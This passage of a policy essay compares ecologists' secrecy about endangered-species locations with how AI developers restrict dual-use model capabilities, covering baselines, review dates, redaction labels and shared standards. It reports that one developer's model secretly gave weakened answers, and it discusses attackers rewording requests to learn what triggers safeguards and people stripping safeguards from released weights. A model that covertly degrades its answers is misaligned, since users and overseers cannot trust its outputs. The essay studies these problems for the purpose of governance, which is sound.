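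The case for general limits is still stronger than this suggests. Publicity can hurt an orchid in only a few ways, but a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically list possible misuses. Altman and Brockman also worry about people losing control of the model, a risk that a plant database doesn't pose. A general measure could prompt an assessment of the harm without deciding the outcome, as Chapman's trigger list does.

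Chapman also warns that a few collectable cacti or orchids can lead institutions to restrict the whole group. Anthropic similarly blocked almost every biology question when it launched Fable 5. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that broadly suppressing AI's dual-use abilities could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research.

### Ask what wrongdoers already have

*We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people who work on advanced technology first consider how much effect the information could have and then how rare it is. This test is much like Chapman's question about what likely collectors already know.

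AI developers call this marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring it with trials like the one in Boston. But Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

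A moving baseline can hide a large increase in risk, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the one before, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times as high, although no single release was much riskier than what already existed. European transport rules avoid this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones.

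Shevlane and Dafoe object to part of the rule. They would take into account what attackers could discover themselves or learn from one another, but not what other researchers have published or will soon publish. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This conflicts with Chapman's principle that public information can't be sensitive.

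Chapman seems right about a coordinate that is already online, because hiding a second copy protects very little while the first is still there. Shevlane and Dafoe seem right about an ability that a rival may release next year, because if every developer uses a rival's expected release to excuse its own, their predictions about one another come true. A developer could compare each new model with the best public model to see what the release adds, and with what people can do using only the internet to see how much risk has built up.

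Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that publication makes the most difference to wrongdoers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, like the foreign dealer in the gecko example. In an AI release, a new insight matters most to experts, working code to less skilled users, and weights to anyone who can't afford to train a model. A developer should therefore consider each part separately when asking what wrongdoers already have.

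### Presume release, and justify the exceptions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for AI safety research than Chapman's written reason and review date. A committee with at least one outside member would write down who could misuse the material and how, how much harm is likely, what could reduce that harm, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. The committee shouldn't approve the restriction if any of these is missing.

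A public log would show what kind of material the researchers had withheld, who signed the decision and when the next review is due. Anyone could challenge an entry, and at least half of the committee hearing the challenge would be new to the case. Navaie fears that without this procedure, the exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity".

Anthropic and OpenAI set no review dates, and some companies have changed their general safety policies without explaining why. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares old and new versions of these policies and records at least one deletion for which it found no explanation. In another case, a company had promised not to release a model externally if it reached the "high" risk level, but the later version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The change may be sensible, but outsiders can judge it only if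 they notice it.

The presumption in favour of release is harder to apply to AI. Chapman can favour release because open data usually help the environment and a mistake normally affects one species. Toh and Jain argue that access to AI should narrow as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. For the weights of the strongest models, that means whoever wants to publish has to justify it. AI researchers didn't start from complete openness, either. According to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), they often chose a less open option than they could have, even under the norms of the time.

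Navaie offers a way to keep part of the presumption in favor of publishing by separating evidence from capability. Drug companies publish their trial protocols and the side effects they find, but not how to make the drug. An AI developer could likewise publish its test results and its reasons for a restriction by default, and withhold the model's weights by default.

Review dates carry over well to AI, though Australia's interval of two to five years would be far too long. Navaie allows a condition in place of a date. One useful condition would be the release of an open-weight model with the same ability, because after that the restriction mostly hinders honest users.

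### Label every alteration

Several recent papers on hazardous AI disclose that they have withheld information, much as a museum discloses that it has withheld a locality. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, includes two pairs of public examples and states that access to the full set of 107 is restricted. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gives combined results and states that it omits instructions that could help someone misuse the findings.

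*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) limits the detail it gives, and its results were disclosed to the Canadian government. Lindenmayer and Scheele recommend much the same to ecologists.

Developers now usually tell users when a weaker model has answered, but they are less open about the evidence behind their safety claims. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, but the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that the public can't see. Labelling redactions doesn't help readers with evidence that was never in the report, so METR tries to mark which conclusions in its own review depend on non-public evidence.

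Labels can also help wrongdoers. The novice study describes itself as a possible attention hazard because it tells people that a model can make up for missing expertise. The risk is greater when the label comes from a model in use. A museum's notice gives every reader the same information, but an attacker can reword a request to a model many times and learn from the notices which versions the safeguard catches.

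A developer can reduce this risk by telling users that a weaker model answered, but not what triggered the switch. The developer can also see repeated attempts in its records. Honest users would still know not to mistake the answer for the best available, so the rule seems worth keeping.

### Less detail, not false detail

Chapman prefers a rounded location to a random point. Similarly, an AI model can give a general explanation, pass the question to a weaker model or refuse, instead of giving a deliberately wrong answer. Developers mostly do this. The one prominent exception was Anthropic, which secretly weakened its answers about AI development and then apologised.

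False detail might protect people better in AI than in ecology. A subtly wrong laboratory method might waste months of someone's time, whereas after a refusal they can immediately try another model. In the Boston trial, the models' accidental mistakes about DNA sequences seemed to hold novices back.

If a model gave false methods to mislead dishonest biologists, honest ones would get them too, because a developer can't reliably tell the two apart. Following a false method could injure an honest researcher or lead to a false result that others build on. Users who knew that a model sometimes lied about biology would also have reason to doubt its correct answers about a blood test. The ecologists' preference for vague information over false information therefore applies at least as strongly to AI.

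### Let vetted people work in a controlled space

AI developers have taken the idea behind EcoCommons' workspace much further than ecologists, since they offer their strongest models only as hosted services.

A workspace keeps the data in, but users still leave with whatever the data or the model helped them produce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) distinguishes the hazard of acquiring information from the hazard of generating a capability. Making a dangerous pathogen has long required hands-on skills that are hard to learn outside a professional laboratory. An AI system connected to an automated laboratory might let an untrusted person make one without those skills. Someone who learns an orchid's location still has to travel there and dig it up, but a user of such a system might only have to order the work.

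Developers therefore have to control what the model does as well as what the user sees. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends human approval for high-risk experiments, limits on what an AI system can buy by itself, and screening by companies that supply biological materials. The closest equivalent in ecology is probably checking airport luggage for plants.

### One rule for every holder

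Chapman proposed a worldwide trigger list partly because hiding an orchid's location in one herbarium fails if another publishes the location with a duplicate specimen. The AI equivalent would be for every developer to use the same thresholds and baselines for the same hazard.

Developers follow this rule less than any of the others. Toh and Jain note that companies assign their own models to risk levels without independent verification. OpenAI has called for shared standards, including standards for when development should slow or stop. Pachocki published the company's perplexity figures to encourage such standards, although competitors can also use the figures to see how far the company has got.

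Ecologists have not managed to organise secure databases on a global scale either. Lindenmayer and Scheele wrote in their World Economic Forum article that nobody had solved this problem.

Ecologists need rules that vary somewhat by place, since a plant can be a weed outside its home country, but a model that writes exploits is dangerous almost anywhere. A bigger problem for AI is developers who don't join the agreement. A herbarium that has no record of the orchid can't reveal where it grows, but an outside developer can train an equally capable model. OpenAI expects open models to approach the level of today's best models. An agreement among a few companies can therefore only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and those companies might also benefit from setting rules that newcomers can't afford to meet.

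### Capability has no decimal places

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) uses GPS coordinates as an example of a scale on which equal steps always mean equal amounts, and argues that AI capability has no such scale. A test can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, just as scoring six out of ten rather than four doesn't make a pupil 50% better at maths. Lewis finds the same problem in measures of how well a model predicts text, which would include perplexity.

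A developer that substitutes a model scoring ten points lower doesn't know how much capability it has withheld, unlike a museum that rounds coordinates. The weaker model may slow an attack slightly or make it impossible. Lewis accepts that scores usually rank models correctly. Estimates of when an open model caught up with a closed one are therefore more trustworthy than claims about the size of the gap between them.

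Even in ecology, though, removing decimal places from coordinates helps only because it makes a thief search for longer. AI developers could measure time too, by recording how long skilled people take to complete a harmless substitute for an attack with the full model, with the weaker one and with neither. The results would show how much protection the weaker model provides, in units that people understand. Developers still couldn't adjust that protection smoothly, because one missing step can make a task impossible.

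### When the method is the finding

Ecologists can usually remove the dangerous part of a paper without spoiling the rest. Mental Floss' *Should Scientists Battle Poachers by Keeping Animal Locations Secret?* describes how Charlotte Reemts of The Nature Conservancy wrote about the star cactus, an endangered plant from a few counties in South Texas. She kept the location vague, included no maps and didn't name the landowner in her acknowledgements.

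Lindenmayer and Scheele contrast this with research on what makes pathogens more virulent. Restrictions on publishing its methods can hold back work that would benefit human health, but people sometimes judge the restrictions necessary because of the danger of bioterrorism.

*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) compares publishing language technology with the best-known dispute over publishing hazardous research. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The Dutch government objected to publication and required him to apply for an export licence, which it later granted. A vague version of his paper could have reported that such a change was possible, but it would have been harder for other virologists to check the result or look for the same change in wild viruses.

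Some AI papers are like the cactus paper. The novice study can leave out instructions because its readers mainly need to know how much the models helped. The paper on computer worms is a harder case because, as it acknowledges, the methods needed to prove the threat could also help someone build a worm. A paper on a new training technique would have almost nothing left if it omitted the technique.

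An editor could ask whether a paper still supports its conclusion without the hazardous detail. If it does, the authors can leave the detail out and say so, as ecologists can with an endangered species' coordinates. If it doesn't, they must publish everything, share the paper only with people they have vetted, or wait.

### More people at risk, and copies that change

A published coordinate can help poachers wipe out one population, whereas misuse of a model could harm people in many countries. The greater potential harm alone doesn't justify more secrecy, because a useful model also benefits far more people than a map of orchid locations. If the possible harm and the benefit are both a thousand times greater, the probability of harm at which release stops being worthwhile stays the same.

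The scale of the worst outcome matters more for AI than for endangered species. Navaie points out that good average performance can hide rare but severe failures. Other industries set limits on such failures. According to Ziosi and colleagues, US aviation aims for no more than one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight hours, and Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable. AI developers have no comparable figure. Navaie doubts that anyone could set a meaningful one for the failures that alignment researchers study, because there is no long record of accidents to draw on. A developer that applies the ecologists' rules to a very severe hazard should therefore demand stronger evidence before release than a herbarium would.

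Nobody can recall published coordinates or published model weights. More importantly, people can change a model after its release, whereas a coordinate stays the same. Toh and Jain describe how users can retrain a model, merge it with others, connect it to tools and pass on the result, so people can learn little about later versions from safety tests on the original. Coordinates also tend to lose their value to thieves once wardens arrive or the plants are gone, but weights can become more dangerous as people build better tools around them.

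*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test again after any material change in a model's training, tools or form of release. But once the weights are published, a developer can't test the changes other people make on their own computers. Before release, it would have to try to remove the safeguards itself and then test the resulting model. The nearest equivalent in ecology is checking whether someone could work out a blurred location by combining it with other sources, but ecologists only have to consider information that already exists.

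### Who gains from a restriction?

AI developers decide how to restrict models that they also sell access to. They may profit from describing a model as too powerful for the public, because this advertises its abilities and supports arguments against open-weight rivals. They may also profit from playing down a danger so that they can sell the model sooner.

Some holders of ecological data in Chapman's survey classed it as sensitive because they hadn't published their own paper yet, hadn't finished the research or hadn't checked the records, none of which protects a species. Similarly, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* observes that when AI researchers withheld results, they usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance so that nobody else would publish first.

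Chapman recommends recording "awaiting publication" as the reason for the restriction and setting an early review date. AI developers could similarly state whether each restriction protects the public or the business. Navaie's system uses the same four levels of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release, for both kinds of restriction, which might let a company present a trade secret as a hazard. However, anyone restricting something as hazardous would have to describe who could misuse it and how, and a purely commercial secret should fail that test if the outside reviewer is independent.

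Such independence may be hard to find. METR saw non-public evidence and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but only because Anthropic cooperated. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but the results suggest that outside checking is uncommon even when researchers haven't hidden anything.
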